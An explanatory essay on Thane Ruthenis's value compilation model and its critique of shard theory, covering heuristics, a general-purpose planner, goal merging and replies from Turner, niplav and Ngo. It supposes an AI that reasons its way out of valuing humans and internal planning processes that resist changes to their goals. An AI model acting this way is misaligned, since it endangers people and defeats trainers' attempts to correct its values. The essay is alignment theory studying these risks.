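# Thane Ruthenis's value compilation model and its case against shard theory's optimism

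## Shard theory and the agent that Ruthenis describes

Value compilation is a proposed account of how a learning agent could come to have general goals. The agent starts with many habits, each of which once worked in some kind of situation. Once it can reason, it works out what the habits are for, merges these purposes into a few broad aims, and pursues those aims even where they conflict with the habits. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), set out the idea in *Value Formation*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong. He built it on shard theory, a view of how minds acquire values that was then only months old. He accepts shard theory as a description of an early stage of minds but rejects the hope for safe AI that its proponents drew from it.

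### How a shard forms

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. They take human values to be "contextually activated influences on decision-making", according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher. They call these influences shards and think that reward creates them.

Shard theory's worked example is a baby learning to get juice. At first the baby moves more or less at random. One of its movements brings juice to its mouth, the taste sets off reward circuitry in the brain, and that circuitry strengthens whatever brain activity had just led up to the sip. After enough repetitions, the baby has a reflex to grab and drink any juice in front of it. Meanwhile, the baby is also learning to predict its surroundings, and it soon has a rough internal picture of the room, including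 things it can't currently see. One day it happens to turn around, sees juice, and reflexively grabs and drinks it. The reward now also strengthens turning around in situations where the baby pictures juice behind it. Many rounds of this tie the reflex into the baby's picture of the world, until the combination, called the juice-shard, can support crude plans for getting juice.

The juice-shard is active only in some situations, and many other shards form alongside it. In CHAI's example, a friend's smile triggers the reward, which strengthens thoughts like "deciding to hang out with the friend" and so builds a friendship shard. When several shards are active at once, Pope and Turner figuratively describe them as bidding for plans. An active juice-shard makes the kinds of plan that used to end in juice more likely, and at this stage it doesn't need to understand what a plan is.

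Shard theory is meant to cover AIs as well as babies. AXRP (2023), an interview podcast, introduced Pope as one of the theory's leading researchers and described the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), an introduction that came out of a training programme for alignment researchers, treats people and artificial neural networks as two cases of one process. It also argues that reward circuitry is too simple to identify which brain activity led to the reward, so it may strengthen nearly everything that ran in the half-minute before the sip. A learner therefore picks up a shard for almost any feature that it can represent and that went along with reward. For someone training an AI, this means that getting a wanted value into the agent should be fairly easy, but many unwanted ones will form too.

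Shard theorists also distinguish the reward function from what the agent wants. The reward function is the rule by which training scores an agent's behaviour, and training then adjusts the agent to suit the score. In "Reward is not the optimization target", one of the essays that Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) brought together in *Shard Theory*, Turner argued against treating this rule as the agent's goal. *Shard Theory: An Overview* uses heroin as an example. People know that the drug massively activates their reward circuitry, but most avoid it because they can foresee that a powerful drug-shard would crowd out everything else they care about. This example is not decisive, since someone who cared only about their total lifetime reward might also avoid addiction. Ruthenis gives a clearer example. Evolution in effect scored stone-age humans on how well they passed on their genes, but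 they had no concept of a gene, so passing on their genes can't have been what they wanted.

### The hope for alignment

Much earlier writing on AI risk assumed that an advanced AI's goal would have to match human values almost exactly, because a powerful optimiser would sacrifice anything the goal left out. Shard theory suggests that, if training produces many shards, it may be enough for one of the strong ones to be concern for people.

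*Shard Theory: An Overview* calls such shards "our representatives on the inside". As the agent gets smarter, the larger shards become able to negotiate with one another, and the human-friendly ones bargain for what humans care about. They needn't win outright, because the shards could be dividing up the use of a large part of the reachable universe, and even a small fraction of that is enormous. On this view, alignment comes in degrees, and each improvement in the science of rewards and values secures a larger share. However, the overview says that the theory as a whole will probably not pan out.

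Ruthenis restates the hope fairly before he argues against it. In his version, the trainers make sure that at least one powerful shard values humans and can influence how the AI thinks about its own thinking. That shard is then well represented in whatever final goals the AI arrives at, so the AI wants to help people even if it also wants to cover much of the cosmos in paperclips.

### The missing middle

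All of this depends on shards bargaining, which the baby's grabbing reflex cannot do. *Shard Theory: An Overview* describes a small shard as a circuit that produces a fixed sequence of behaviour when it meets its cue, and an adult's large shards as "intelligent enough to scheme at the other shards". It explains little about how one develops into the other beyond remarking that small shards chain together into bigger ones.

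Turner's longest illustration, in "A shot at the diamond-alignment problem", follows the same pattern. He imagines trainers who reward an AI for approaching diamonds. The AI starts with a rule like "if a diamond is in view, move towards it". By the end, its shards can detect that they interfere with each other, and they converge on a single stable utility function, meaning one consistent ranking of outcomes that applies in every situation.

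A commenter on that story objected that the theory had skipped the important part. The commenter said alignment researchers had always expected an AI to start as a bag of heuristics and end as a rational agent, but didn't know how one became the other. Shard theory seemed to explain this by positing small rational agents inside the big one, whose origin was just as mysterious. Turner replied that the gap was smaller than the commenter claimed but still substantial, and that he was trying to write pseudocode for how a mind made of shards might plan and reflect. He also doubted that mature shards were best described as rational agents, but was not sure how else to describe them. Another critic complained that shard theorists were so determined to rebut the idea that an AI is a utility maximiser that they neglected the most interesting question about shards, how collections of them give rise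 to rational agents.

The objection matters for shard theory's optimism because a human-friendly shard is useful only if it is still friendly and influential after the transition. A theory that is vague about the transition gives no guarantee of either.

*Value Formation* tries to describe that transition. It was online by 1 December 2022, when a comment elsewhere on LessWrong linked to it. Ruthenis asks how powerful agents "found by a greedy selection process arrive at their morals", and he wants an answer detailed enough to show where an intervention could give people control over the result. By the end he has become much more sceptical that any such intervention would work. In a footnote, he says he still thinks shard theory is "basically correct". He disagrees about what happens to shards once the mind that contains them can plan in general.

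### The parts of the toy agent

Ruthenis works with a deliberately simple agent in a simplified world. The world is a causal graph, a network of nodes in which each node stands for some quantity and arrows run from causes to effects. His earlier post *Convergence Towards World-Models* gives the rule by which such a world changes. At every step, each node takes a new value that depends on its own previous value and on those of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it:

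$$x_i^{t+1} = f_i\left(x_i^t,\ X^t_{pa(x_i)}\right)$$

A few nodes have special roles. The agent can read the observation nodes and set the action nodes. A function $U: R^t \to \mathbb{R}$ turns the current values of the reward nodes into a single number, the agent's score. In the juice case, what the baby sees would be observations, its arm movements would be actions, and sugar on the tongue would be a reward node. Each turn, the agent reads its observations and acts, the world updates, and $U$ gives the score. Turner disliked the letter $U$ here, with some reason, since it usually stands for utility, which is what an agent wants, but here stands for the reward function.

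The process that shapes the agent could be gradient descent (the standard method for training neural networks), evolution, or the reward circuitry of a brain. Ruthenis requires only that it be unintelligent and greedy. It makes small changes, each of which has to improve performance more or less immediately, so it cannot make the agent worse now to make it better later. Real training is noisier than this, but much of the argument that follows depends on the idealisation.

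The agent has a world-model, $M$, which is also a causal graph. The agent uses it to infer things it can't observe directly. The model has several levels, so "an atom" and "a spider" can both be nodes in it, even if the real world contains only atoms. Ruthenis thinks the model starts out in pieces, with knowledge about cats in a cat-detecting circuit and knowledge about mice in a mouse-detecting one. But the presence of a cat changes the odds of finding a mouse, so pooling the knowledge improves prediction, and training gradually produces one shared model. Turner asked what makes such a model more "explicit" than a simple connection from a cat-detector to an animal-detector. Ruthenis answered that explicit knowledge is whatever the agent's deliberate planning can access and reuse freely. He admitted that this makes his definition of the world-model somewhat circular, and he accepted the circularity.

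The agent's habits are its heuristics, and these are roughly what shard theory calls shards. Formally, a heuristic is a function

$$h: M_s \to A_s$$

from some part of the world-model to some set of actions. In an exchange with Turner, Ruthenis gave the example of someone resting at night in an unfamiliar forest who hears crunching nearby, and who is suddenly alert and looking towards the noise without knowing why. Training built that response because responses like it went along with higher reward. The person has only the urge. The reason for the urge isn't written down anywhere in their world-model, and training never gave the heuristic a label that states its purpose.

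Each heuristic also has an activation strength, $D: M_s \to \mathbb{R}$, which measures how strongly it pushes in the present situation. All the heuristics register their strengths in a shared channel, which handles cases where two heuristics recommend incompatible actions and cases where it works best for one to fire whenever another does. The strengths have no common scale. If one heuristic ranges from 0 to 10 and another from 30 to 500, the second overrides the first whenever they conflict.

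Ruthenis picks up the story at a particular moment. The heuristics together are already far better than chance; he suggests, as an example, that they always secure at least half of the possible reward. But the environment is too complicated for fixed habits to be enough, and so training has just built a planner, which he calls General-Purpose Search, or GPS:

$$\mathrm{GPS}: M^t \times M_s \times M_s^G \to A_s^G$$

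The planner takes the current state of the world-model, a selection of nodes in it, and target values for those nodes. It returns the available actions that would bring the nodes closest to their targets, which means minimising $|M_s^t - M_s^G|$. Given "juice in hand" as a target, it works out how to get juice, even in a house where no juice reflex would fire. It searches only the world-model, so errors in the model can make its plans fail.

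Turner objected strongly to the word "minimise". If he wants an ice cream within three hours, he doesn't search for the plan that makes getting one as certain as possible, which might mean spending all his money hiring friends to buy ice cream from different shops. Ruthenis replied that the planner also has to account for the effort of planning, so a minor errand, unlike a very important matter, comes with an instruction not to think very hard. He added that his first version of the planner had no minimum in it and that the rest of the argument still worked. His answer is reasonable for ice cream, but it makes the planner looser than the formula and leaves open how hard a much more capable agent would pursue the things it considers important.

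### Wrapper-minds

A planner of this kind will work towards any target, so the agent's character depends on what supplies the targets. One possibility is a wrapper-mind, an agent whose whole cognition serves one fixed goal. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022) coined the term in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*. A wrapper-mind can learn, change its plans and rebuild its model of the world, but nothing it learns alters the goal. nostalgebraist contrasted this with human values, which have to stay open to revision, as beliefs do, and considered superintelligent wrapper-minds far worse than superintelligent agents without that structure.

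The stock example of a wrapper-mind is a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but Vladimir Nesov, commenting on nostalgebraist's post, pointed out that its goal could be as intricate as human values. An agent whose goal can change isn't necessarily safe either. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, imagined an AI that maximises paperclips until it sees a walrus in a hat, and from then on maximises staples. It isn't a wrapper-mind, but it would still be dangerous. It is also unclear whether some agents fit the definition. A third commenter asked about a paperclip machine instructed to learn from humans what counts as a paperclip, so that its instruction stays fixed while what it counts as a paperclip changes.

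The toy agent is not a wrapper-mind when its planner first appears. It would be one if training gave the planner the reward nodes at the start of every episode, with their best possible values as the target, but Ruthenis thinks that greedy training will almost never do this. The world-model may not contain the reward nodes at all, just as the stone-age humans' world-models did not contain genes. Even if it does, most of what the agent knows about acting well is in its heuristics, which the planner can't read. A planner that took over and ignored the heuristics would do worse than they did, and greedy training does not take a step that makes the agent worse. The planner's first targets therefore have to come from the heuristics.

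## How goals are read out of heuristics and merged

In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis considers a way to aim the planner at reward without losing what the heuristics know. Training would give the planner reward as its target, along with the information that the rest of the mind contains useful knowledge to extract. With unlimited time to think, the agent could extract all of that knowledge before acting, but a real agent has to do both at once. The target is also hard to build. Even if the world-model already contains the reward nodes, turning them into something the planner can use might take many small updates. The planner would contribute nothing until those updates were finished, so greedy training would never start on them.

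Greedy training can easily let the heuristics call on the planner. A heuristic can supply the planner's target, as pain does when it makes someone think only about how to stop it. It can bias the search, as when fear makes a person avoid considering a whole class of plans. Or it can override the result, as when someone staggers back from a threat regardless of what they were planning to do. Ruthenis expects all of these. He imagines a heuristic that checks where a predator might be hiding. Before the planner existed, this heuristic ran a crude, fixed analysis. Now it can pass the question to the planner, with a few ideas to start from, and get a better answer.

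### From a habit to a goal

At this stage the planner serves the heuristics but has only vague information about their purposes. Training could rewrite the heuristics one by one in a format the planner can read. It could also improve the planner's ability to infer what they do, which Ruthenis thinks would plausibly be faster. He adds in a footnote that this depends on the training scheme, because long episodes give the agent more time to work things out for itself.

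The agent gathers statistics on its own heuristics, tracking what triggers each one, which others fire alongside it or suppress it, and what happens when the agent acts on it. It can also imagine a situation and see what urge comes up, without waiting for a real case. Ruthenis thinks people use moral thought experiments to study their ethical instincts in this way.

If an animal attacks the person alarmed by crunching in the forest at night, the person can look back, see that the alarm was useful, and state a rule about such noises. The rule lets them plan ahead, for instance by not camping beside a waterfall that would drown out the noises, and they can teach it to a child who never acquired the reflex. They can also ask why it makes sense to be on guard. A likely answer is that it lowers the chance of being ambushed by a predator, so "avoid being ambushed" is the contextual goal. With this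 goal in mind, they can take precautions that were never part of the reflex, such as watching for grass that moves silently. They can also override the reflex and stay where they are when they hear crunching in a forest they know to be free of predators.

Ruthenis represents a contextual goal as a node of the world-model paired with a target value. He assumes that the heuristic activates more strongly as the node moves further from that target. The node is usually something local rather than reward itself. For example, training may have produced an agent's chess heuristics because winning led to reward, but the heuristics deal only with the chessboard, and their effect on anything beyond it is noisy. The agent infers the goal "win at chess" because it describes those heuristics best. Even an agent that interprets its heuristics correctly therefore ends up with proxies for reward.

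A commenter on *Value Formation* doubted that training would ever push an agent to make its heuristics' goals explicit, since heuristics that can call on a planner might already score too well in training for this to help. Ruthenis answered with the example of someone who learns to make people happy by following one society's norms. If training never leaves that society, the norms are good enough and learning stops there. But if training keeps moving the learner between societies with different norms, the old norms keep failing, and a learner who can work out what the norms were for does better. This is a fair answer, but it makes value compilation depend on how varied the training is.

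### Why the goals would merge

Although any single contextual goal is a poor guide to reward, the whole collection is a good one because the heuristics together were already earning a good share of the reward. Ruthenis gives four reasons why the agent would compress this collection into something smaller.

- An agent that follows whichever goal is active at the moment will keep undoing its own work. Others could exploit it with a series of trades that each look attractive and together leave it worse off.
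- A long list of goals is slow to consult. Reflexes were fast because they just happened, but someone who deliberately runs through all of them may get clubbed on the head before reaching the end.
- Training may build in a drive to merge, since only the combination is a good guide to reward.
- Merged goals carry over better to unfamiliar places. Someone who has absorbed only the norms of one small culture would be lost in an alien civilisation, where a utilitarian who cares about satisfying preferences could still make moral judgements.

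The point about speed is weak, since an agent could leave its reflexes alone or look up only the goals that apply. Turner disputed the point about exploitation, which rests on coherence theorems, mathematical results about which patterns of choice leave an agent open to exploitation. He denied that these theorems imply an agent that pursues one goal in every situation. He thinks of utility as a way to measure particular trade-offs, such as between ice cream and diamonds. Another commenter pointed out that someone who values time with their family wouldn't begin by spending several years working out a complete ranking of possible worlds.

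Ruthenis partly changed his view in the comments on *Value Formation*. He no longer thought that shards would favour merging for their own sake. He now argued that greedy training builds a tendency to merge into any sufficiently advanced mind, in effect an instruction to "figure out what you're optimized for, and go do that". On this view, the case for merging rests mainly on the last two reasons.

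### Conjunction

The agent merges goals by thinking, not through training. When it notices that pursuing two goals keeps some downstream quantity steady, it guesses that this was the purpose of both and replaces them with a goal about that quantity. Ruthenis calls this conjunction. It is the same inference that led from the habit to the contextual goal, applied to goals instead of habits.

An invented example with small numbers shows what changes. Suppose an agent has the goals $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, and a third quantity depends on both:

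$$z = x + y$$

As long as the agent meets both goals, $z$ stays at 5. The agent concludes that this was the point and adopts the goal "keep $z$ at 5", which is roughly as strong as the two old goals together. Then the world changes, and the relationship becomes

$$z = x + 2y$$

If the agent had kept its original goals, it would hold $x$ at 3 and $y$ at 2, and $z$ would rise to 7. With the merged goal, it keeps $x$ at 3 and lowers $y$ to 1, which brings $z$ back to 5. It could equally have chosen $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, because it no longer pursues either of the old targets.

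Ruthenis's human example is a woman who instinctively shrinks from murder. She decides that her real objection is to people dying, starts trying to minimise deaths, and becomes able to kill a serial killer. Similarly, a vain man who decides that he loved expensive cars for their status can trade them for yachts. Merged goals can merge again. In the forest case, "avoid ambushes", "escape fights you can't win" and "live where there is plenty of prey" might become "avoid death". That goal might then merge with "make my loved ones happy" and "amass resources for the tribe" into a concern for human prosperity.

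Each merger is a guess. In the numerical example, holding $x$ at 3 and $y$ at 2 also holds their product at 6 and their difference at 1. If the world-model has nodes for those quantities too, the agent can't tell from its observations which one mattered, and a wrong guess may go unnoticed until conditions change. Ruthenis accepts that the planner has no direct access to the truth about the heuristics and can't be certain that a merger was valid. He also accepts that several final sets of goals may fit the same heuristics.

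### Trade-offs, and taking goals apart

Many goals have no common purpose that the agent can find. Ruthenis's example is a person's taste in fruit and their opinion of the Oxford comma. The agent keeps both, in case its world-model later connects them. He calls this disjunction, and it becomes difficult only when the goals compete. The agent can then look at its heuristics, which already settled such contests by activation strength. It looks for the plan that minimizes the expected sum of all the activation strengths.

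Suppose that the agent in the example never merged its goals, and that $x + y$ now can't exceed 4. Each unit by which it misses its target for $x$ costs 3, and each unit for $y$ costs 2:

$$C = 3\,|x - 3| + 2\,|y - 2|, \qquad x + y \le 4$$

Giving up one unit of $y$ means a loss of 2, giving up one unit of $x$ a loss of 3, and giving up half a unit of each a loss of 2.5. The agent therefore settles on $x = 3$ and $y = 1$. But suppose that $y$ is worthless unless the agent gets all of it, so that any shortfall means losing the full 4. Giving up a unit of $x$ is then the smaller loss. Ruthenis says that the right trade-off depends heavily on details like this one, and he admits that he couldn't find a "general yet compact" way to describe how conflicts get resolved. The weights on $x$ and $y$ are questionable too. Activation strengths never had a common scale, so they reflect which heuristic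 had to win in training, and this may be a poor guide to how much each goal matters elsewhere.

Turner called the summed cost a "bizarre GPS goal" and doubted that activation strength strictly rises with distance from a target. Ruthenis replied that his argument requires only that heuristics favour some states of the world-model over others. These preferences are enough to create trade-offs for the agent, but they don't supply the numbers needed to settle them.

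Two goals can also be directly opposed, like a desire to smoke and a desire to stay healthy. If one is always stronger, it suppresses the other completely. But if the losing goal was itself formed by merging other goals, the agent can decompile it into them. *Value Formation* splits the desire to smoke into wanting a way to relax under stress and wanting to feel cool, then recombines the two as a habit of carrying a fabulous fidget toy. Ruthenis concedes that this is not quite realistic, because people who smoke to relax and feel cool would stop if smoking no longer had that effect, so smoking itself was never their merged goal.

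Decompilation also explains what an agent can do when something it values turns out not to exist. A believer who loses their faith has a goal that no longer refers to anything in their world-model. They can go back to what made them care about God, perhaps a wish for a higher purpose or a community to belong to, and look for other ways to satisfy that wish. Most discoveries are less drastic. Someone who stops believing in souls may transfer their concern to minds. Learning that people consist of cells needn't change anything, because "a person" is still a sensible thing to care about.

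If the original heuristics were also about something unreal, the agent has nothing to fall back on and may have to suppress them. Ruthenis thinks this is unlikely to be true of all the heuristics, because many concern the agent's own mental actions, which certainly exist. The procedure assumes that the agent remembers how it arrived at its goals.

### Repairing inconsistent preferences

niplav took up a more formal version of the search for a general rule in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* (2024), which lists Ruthenis's essay as related work. niplav asked how to turn inconsistent preferences into consistent ones, where consistent preferences are those that obey four axioms set out by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that an agent with such preferences ranks its options as if by a single numerical utility. Where chance plays no part, only two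 of the axioms can fail. One requires that the agent can compare any two options, and the other requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. niplav draws the preferences as a graph, with an arrow from each preferred option to the one it beats, then adds and removes as few arrows as possible to make the graph a strict ranking.

The simplest inconsistency is a three-way cycle, $A \succ B \succ C \succ A$. Reversing any one arrow repairs it and takes two edits, removing the arrow and adding its opposite.

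| Preference reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| $C \succ A$ | A, B, C |
| $A \succ B$ | B, C, A |
| $B \succ C$ | C, A, B |

The three repairs are equally small, and each ranks a different option first. The agent can't use the rule to choose among the repairs.

Such ties are common. niplav computed the smallest repairs for every possible graph with up to five options. With three options, 28% of the graphs have a unique smallest repair. With five, fewer than 10% do, and the average graph has more than nine equally small repairs. niplav conjectures that this average grows without limit but couldn't prove it. Finding even one smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large cases.

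niplav also tried HodgeRank, a faster method that Jiang and colleagues developed in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008). It gives every option a score, chosen so that the differences between scores match the stated preferences as closely as possible, and separates out whatever merely runs in circles. The 2008 paper imagines gourmets who can't agree on a ranking of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. HodgeRank always returns one answer if ties are allowed. For the three-way cycle, however, the answer is that all three options are equally good, which is consistent but of little use to an agent that has to pick one.

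Both methods can also damage preferences that were already consistent. Someone might rank fruits consistently and dairy products consistently, but be inconsistent about food as a whole. niplav shows that repairing the whole set can reverse some of the preferences within those consistent groups. Gradual repair is no safer. niplav quotes an example from Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them exactly as much as pears, but its preferences remain just as incoherent.

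When the agent's picture of the world changes, niplav's method translates each old option into a weighted set of new ones. For example, someone who prefers land animals to flying ones, and flying ones to water animals, ends up with preferences among mammals, birds, insects and fish, which may contain a cycle to repair. A concept that turns out to refer to nothing gets a weight of zero and drops out. The believer's preference for God would therefore disappear, because the graph doesn't record what the preference was made from. Ruthenis's agent does have that record, but Ruthenis gives no exact procedure for using it. Neither writer has a full solution for choices under risk, which a planner minimising expected cost would need. niplav found no workable way to represent every inconsistent preference over gambles.

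### Whether the planner is separate

All of this requires a planner that can examine the heuristics from outside. In the comments on *Value Formation*, Turner said he expected the planner itself to be made of heuristics. One might check recent memory for anything relevant to the goal, and another might suggest five candidate outcomes for the shards to bid on. He saw no reason why shards would lose control to such a planner. A commenter on one of Turner's essays went further and argued that planning is just the shards' ordinary activity, with each output fed back in as the next input, much as a language model writes a long text piece by piece. On that view, the mind has no separate part that could read out the shards' goals.

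Ruthenis answered that search draws on heuristics, such as reusing a plan that worked before, but isn't made of them. He thinks search is a fairly simple procedure, roughly the same for every goal, and that the complexity is in the world-model being searched. He supported this informally, citing the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's model of consciousness and saying that his own urges seemed less open to inspection than his thoughts about them.

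He also gave the example of a man who is afraid of spiders and bets that he can sleep in a haunted house. The man never pictures the night in detail, so he doesn't think of spiders and feels no fear of them until he wakes up with one on his nose. If he had known "no spiders" as an explicit goal, he would have checked the plan against it and refused the bet. The commenter agreed that people can learn to make such checks, but argued that finding spiders wouldn't change the man's plan unless something in him, the old shard, still recoiled from them.

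This reply exposes a gap in the account. An agent that learns one of its habits keeps $y$ at 2 has learned a fact about itself, but it need not adopt $y = 2$ as a target. When the commenter pressed him on this, Ruthenis said he wasn't entirely sure of the mechanism. He gave the example of people who order a cake for next week while they feel sick, planning for an appetite they don't currently have. He suggested that they have something like a higher-level shard that acts on predictions about the other shards, and that in a mature mind it takes over more and more of the planning. This position is closer to his critics' than the talk of a separate planner suggests, because they can accept that such a shard exists and still doubt that it takes over.

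Turner also distrusted the minimum in the planner's formula because, as a rule of thumb, he thinks a "max" or "min" in an account of what motivates a mind is almost always a sign of a mistake. Ruthenis granted that an agent needn't want as much as possible of what it values. It might want only a thousand ice creams, for example, but he expected it then to maximise its chance of getting them. He added that settling for the first good plan wouldn't limit a very capable agent much, since its first plan might be extraordinarily thorough.

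## The argument against shard theory's hope, and the replies

Shard theorists hope that if training gives an AI a strong shard for human welfare, the AI will still care about people when it is far more capable. Ruthenis thinks that merging could remove this concern even if no rival shard ever overpowers it. His argument in *Value Formation* comes down to four premises:

1. An AI comes out of training with a strong value for humans, alongside many other values.
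2. As it learns to reason about itself, it merges its values into fewer, more abstract goals.
3. Once it has a merged goal, it stops caring about the values that went into it, except as ways to achieve the new goal.
4. Humans may not be the best way to achieve the goal that replaces the value for humans.

If all four are true, the AI may give humans up, however strong the original value was.

The vain man who traded his cars for yachts shows how this could happen. As a child he loved the cars for themselves, but once he decided that he really valued status, he loved them only as examples of it. Ruthenis fears that an AI could similarly decide that it likes humanity only as an example of something more general. That might be something nice, such as all possible sapient life, or something closer to paperclips. Even the nice version could be fatal to humanity, because the AI might conclude that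 something other than humans would fulfill that value better.

A commenter on *Value Formation* doubted this, arguing that a merged value should still fit the behaviour that training rewarded, which includes not killing everyone. Ruthenis replied that merged values often lead to different behaviour. For example, someone who follows norms only to make people happy will drop a norm after moving to a place where nobody minds if it's broken. When the commenter asked what a good extension of human values to unfamiliar situations would look like, Ruthenis said he had no idea, beyond some kind of utopia, and that he had modelled how moral philosophy proceeds without solving it.

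So the argument shows that an AI could lose its concern for humans, not that it probably would. Ruthenis is also pessimistic because he thinks the outcome would be hard to predict. He suspects that even with well-chosen starting values, only some of the possible final goals would leave humanity alive. The outcome also depends on the order in which values are merged. In his example, someone enjoys looking at spiders and reading about them but would flee from a real one. If they live where spiders are rare, they may conclude that they like spiders, then move abroad and be frightened by real ones. They might then decide to like spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear. If the fear had come up as often as the enjoyment from the start, they might have decided that spiders are neat but too creepy.

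An AI whose heuristics stay fixed after training could undo a bad merger and retry from the original heuristics, so the order of mergers may matter less for it. Ruthenis expects it to have the vain man's problem anyway. Trainers would have to follow the AI's reasoning all the way to superintelligence to choose starting values that lead to a safe outcome, and he considers that hopeless.

### How accurate the value has to be

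Ruthenis also claims that the AI's value for humans would have to match human values perfectly. Turner said he didn't see why, and Ruthenis replied with an example he admitted was unrealistic. Suppose an AI has a powerful shard for human welfare that happens to give no weight to someone's thumb being torn off, or to the consequences. It also has a weaker shard that favors seeing people lose their fingers. The planner tries to satisfy all the AI's values together, so it finds the gap and settles on a merged value that permits tearing off fingers for fun.

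The toy agent's method of adding up activation strengths shows what the example depends on. Suppose the sadistic shard gains 2 from a plan that costs someone a thumb. The shard for human welfare registers a harm $h$, multiplied by its strength $w$. The agent rejects the plan only if

$$w h > 2$$

If $h$ is zero, no strength is enough to protect the thumb, but if $h$ is even 0.01, any strength above 200 is enough. The example therefore works only if the shard doesn't care about thumbs at all. A strong enough shard that cares too little about thumbs could still protect them, which is closer to Turner's view than to the claim that the value must be perfect.

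Turner made his own argument against requiring perfection in an essay from around the same time. He thinks of a value as a large collection of influences on decisions. Someone who values candy may grab it on sight, plan to get some when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. If they stopped salivating, they would still value candy. Similarly, a student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school.

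Turner thinks the demand for perfection comes from imagining an agent that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure. His example is a mother who wants her son to work hard. If she makes him care about her evaluation of his work, he has a reason to look for plans that fool her, so her judgement has to be right about every plan he can think of. If he cares about working hard, he has no reason to fool her. Values, Turner writes, "steer optimization; they are not optimized against". An AI that values diamonds could probably find a plan that would trick it into expecting a huge number of them, but it can foresee that looking for such a plan wouldn't produce diamonds.

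This is a good answer to the worry that an agent will fool itself, but it doesn't settle the thumb case, where a different value in the same agent benefits from the gap. Turner's essay also describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the tendency. A strong shard for human welfare might likewise lead the AI to remove its sadistic shard, but only if the sadistic shard's goal conflicts with the welfare shard, and in Ruthenis's example it doesn't.

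Turner also asked why a shard that values humans would ever bid for a plan in which people die. Ruthenis agreed that it wouldn't, but he expects shards to influence an advanced agent's decisions less than the planner's interpretation of what they are for. He thinks an AI could override its human-friendly shard, much as the person in a predator-free forest overrides their alarm. The comparison assumes what he needs to show. The person ignores the alarm because they still care about being safe and know that they are. An AI would have a similar reason to ignore its concern for humans only if it had already decided that the concern was for the sake of something else.

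### Do reflective people abandon their values?

In the discussion under Turner's essay, Ruthenis suggested that a kind person who started out with values like not killing, cheering people up and being a good friend could combine them into utilitarianism and become a well-meaning extremist. A commenter asked how many people this happens to. The commenter thought it was rare even among the philosophically minded, who tend to wear utilitarianism "as attire" but still make nearly all their decisions as they did before. One reason is that their existing values steer them away from seriously trying to get rid of those values.

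Ruthenis accepted that most people are like this, but said they are new to being agents. Some effective altruists and members of the LessWrong community do try to live by their abstract conclusions, and he expects a superintelligence to take its conclusions at least as seriously. The commenter doubted that even these people change their motives much, rather than finding new justifications for the old ones.

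Ruthenis cannot easily dismiss the commenter's point about people, because his own evidence for merging is mostly stories about people. If the vain man supports his model, the many people who never make such a trade should count against it, though they are weak evidence about a mind far more capable than any human's.

The commenter also argued that merging would be risky for the AI itself. An AI with complicated values would, like humans, find it hard to write them down as one precise goal, and it could lose everything it cares about if it made a mistake. If it needed a successor, it could copy itself instead. Ruthenis agreed that merging values would be a challenge at first but thought that a superintelligence would find it trivial. This reply creates a difficulty for his main argument, because an AI that can merge its values without error should also notice, before it adopts a merged goal,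 that the goal would sacrifice people it still cares about.

### Freezing the merge

Another commenter on *Value Formation* asked why the rest of the mind would let this happen. By this stage the AI is running many planning processes, each pursuing a goal inferred from its heuristics. A process that detected its goal being merged into something unrecognisable would have a reason to interfere. The others would have the same reason, so they might cooperate to prevent merging.

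Ruthenis doubted this for two reasons. Most planning processes have a narrow task, so a planner working out how to escape certain death isn't also monitoring the agent's moral philosophy. The drive to merge may also be in place before the agent is sophisticated enough to resist it. The commenter answered that processes that protect their goals would gradually eliminate those that don't. Ruthenis replied that quick habits are too useful to be eliminated, and that values can protect one another. For example, a desire to be healthy might push an agent to remove its taste for chips, but a broader wish to enjoy things could preserve it. This is mildly encouraging for shard theorists, since a value for humans might survive even if it can't defend itself.

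Ruthenis conceded that some people resist merging their values. They distrust abstract arguments about the greater good and refuse to give up firm moral rules for utilitarianism. He said the drive to merge varies in strength and the process can stop at any point. He then suggested that stopping it partway might be useful. An AI that never merged its values would cope badly with new situations, but one that merged them as far as possible might reason its way out of caring about humans. Perhaps trainers could shift the balance of power inside the AI so that merging stops just before that point. He said he might be missing a reason this wouldn't work, but that it looked "promising at first glance".

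Ruthenis had been much less hopeful about a similar idea in a footnote to the post. The idea was to give the AI a shard that absolutely forbids it to fold humanity into something more abstract, just as people wouldn't kill someone they love and replace them with a "better" version. He wasn't sure whether this would work but was sceptical, because he thought it would take such thorough control over the AI's mind that the trainers could use the same control to align it perfectly.

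The footnote's shard has to detect and block one kind of conclusion, however the AI reaches it. Weakening the general drive to merge is cruder and might need less control, but someone would still have to know where to stop. Ruthenis's model also gives some reason to expect freezing without any intervention, because heuristics that can interfere with merging have an advantage over those that can't. He thinks such heuristics are as likely to arise in AIs as in humans, but nothing guarantees that the values they protect will include concern for people.

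### Value systematization

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo described value systematization, a process much like value compilation in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo shared some of Ruthenis's doubts about shard theory's optimism. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is only a means, and start lying whenever it helps. But he described systematization as a trade-off between simplicity and preserving existing values. He expected early advanced AIs to be, if anything, more attached to their existing values than humans are, because they have less need to conserve memory.

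Ruthenis replied that he had once held a nearly identical model but had moved away from it. That model assumed that training always builds in a drive to merge, or that agents develop one themselves, and that this drive is strong enough to override the original values. He no longer saw why this should be true. He still found his earlier story about training plausible, though highly convoluted, but now thought no such drive was needed.

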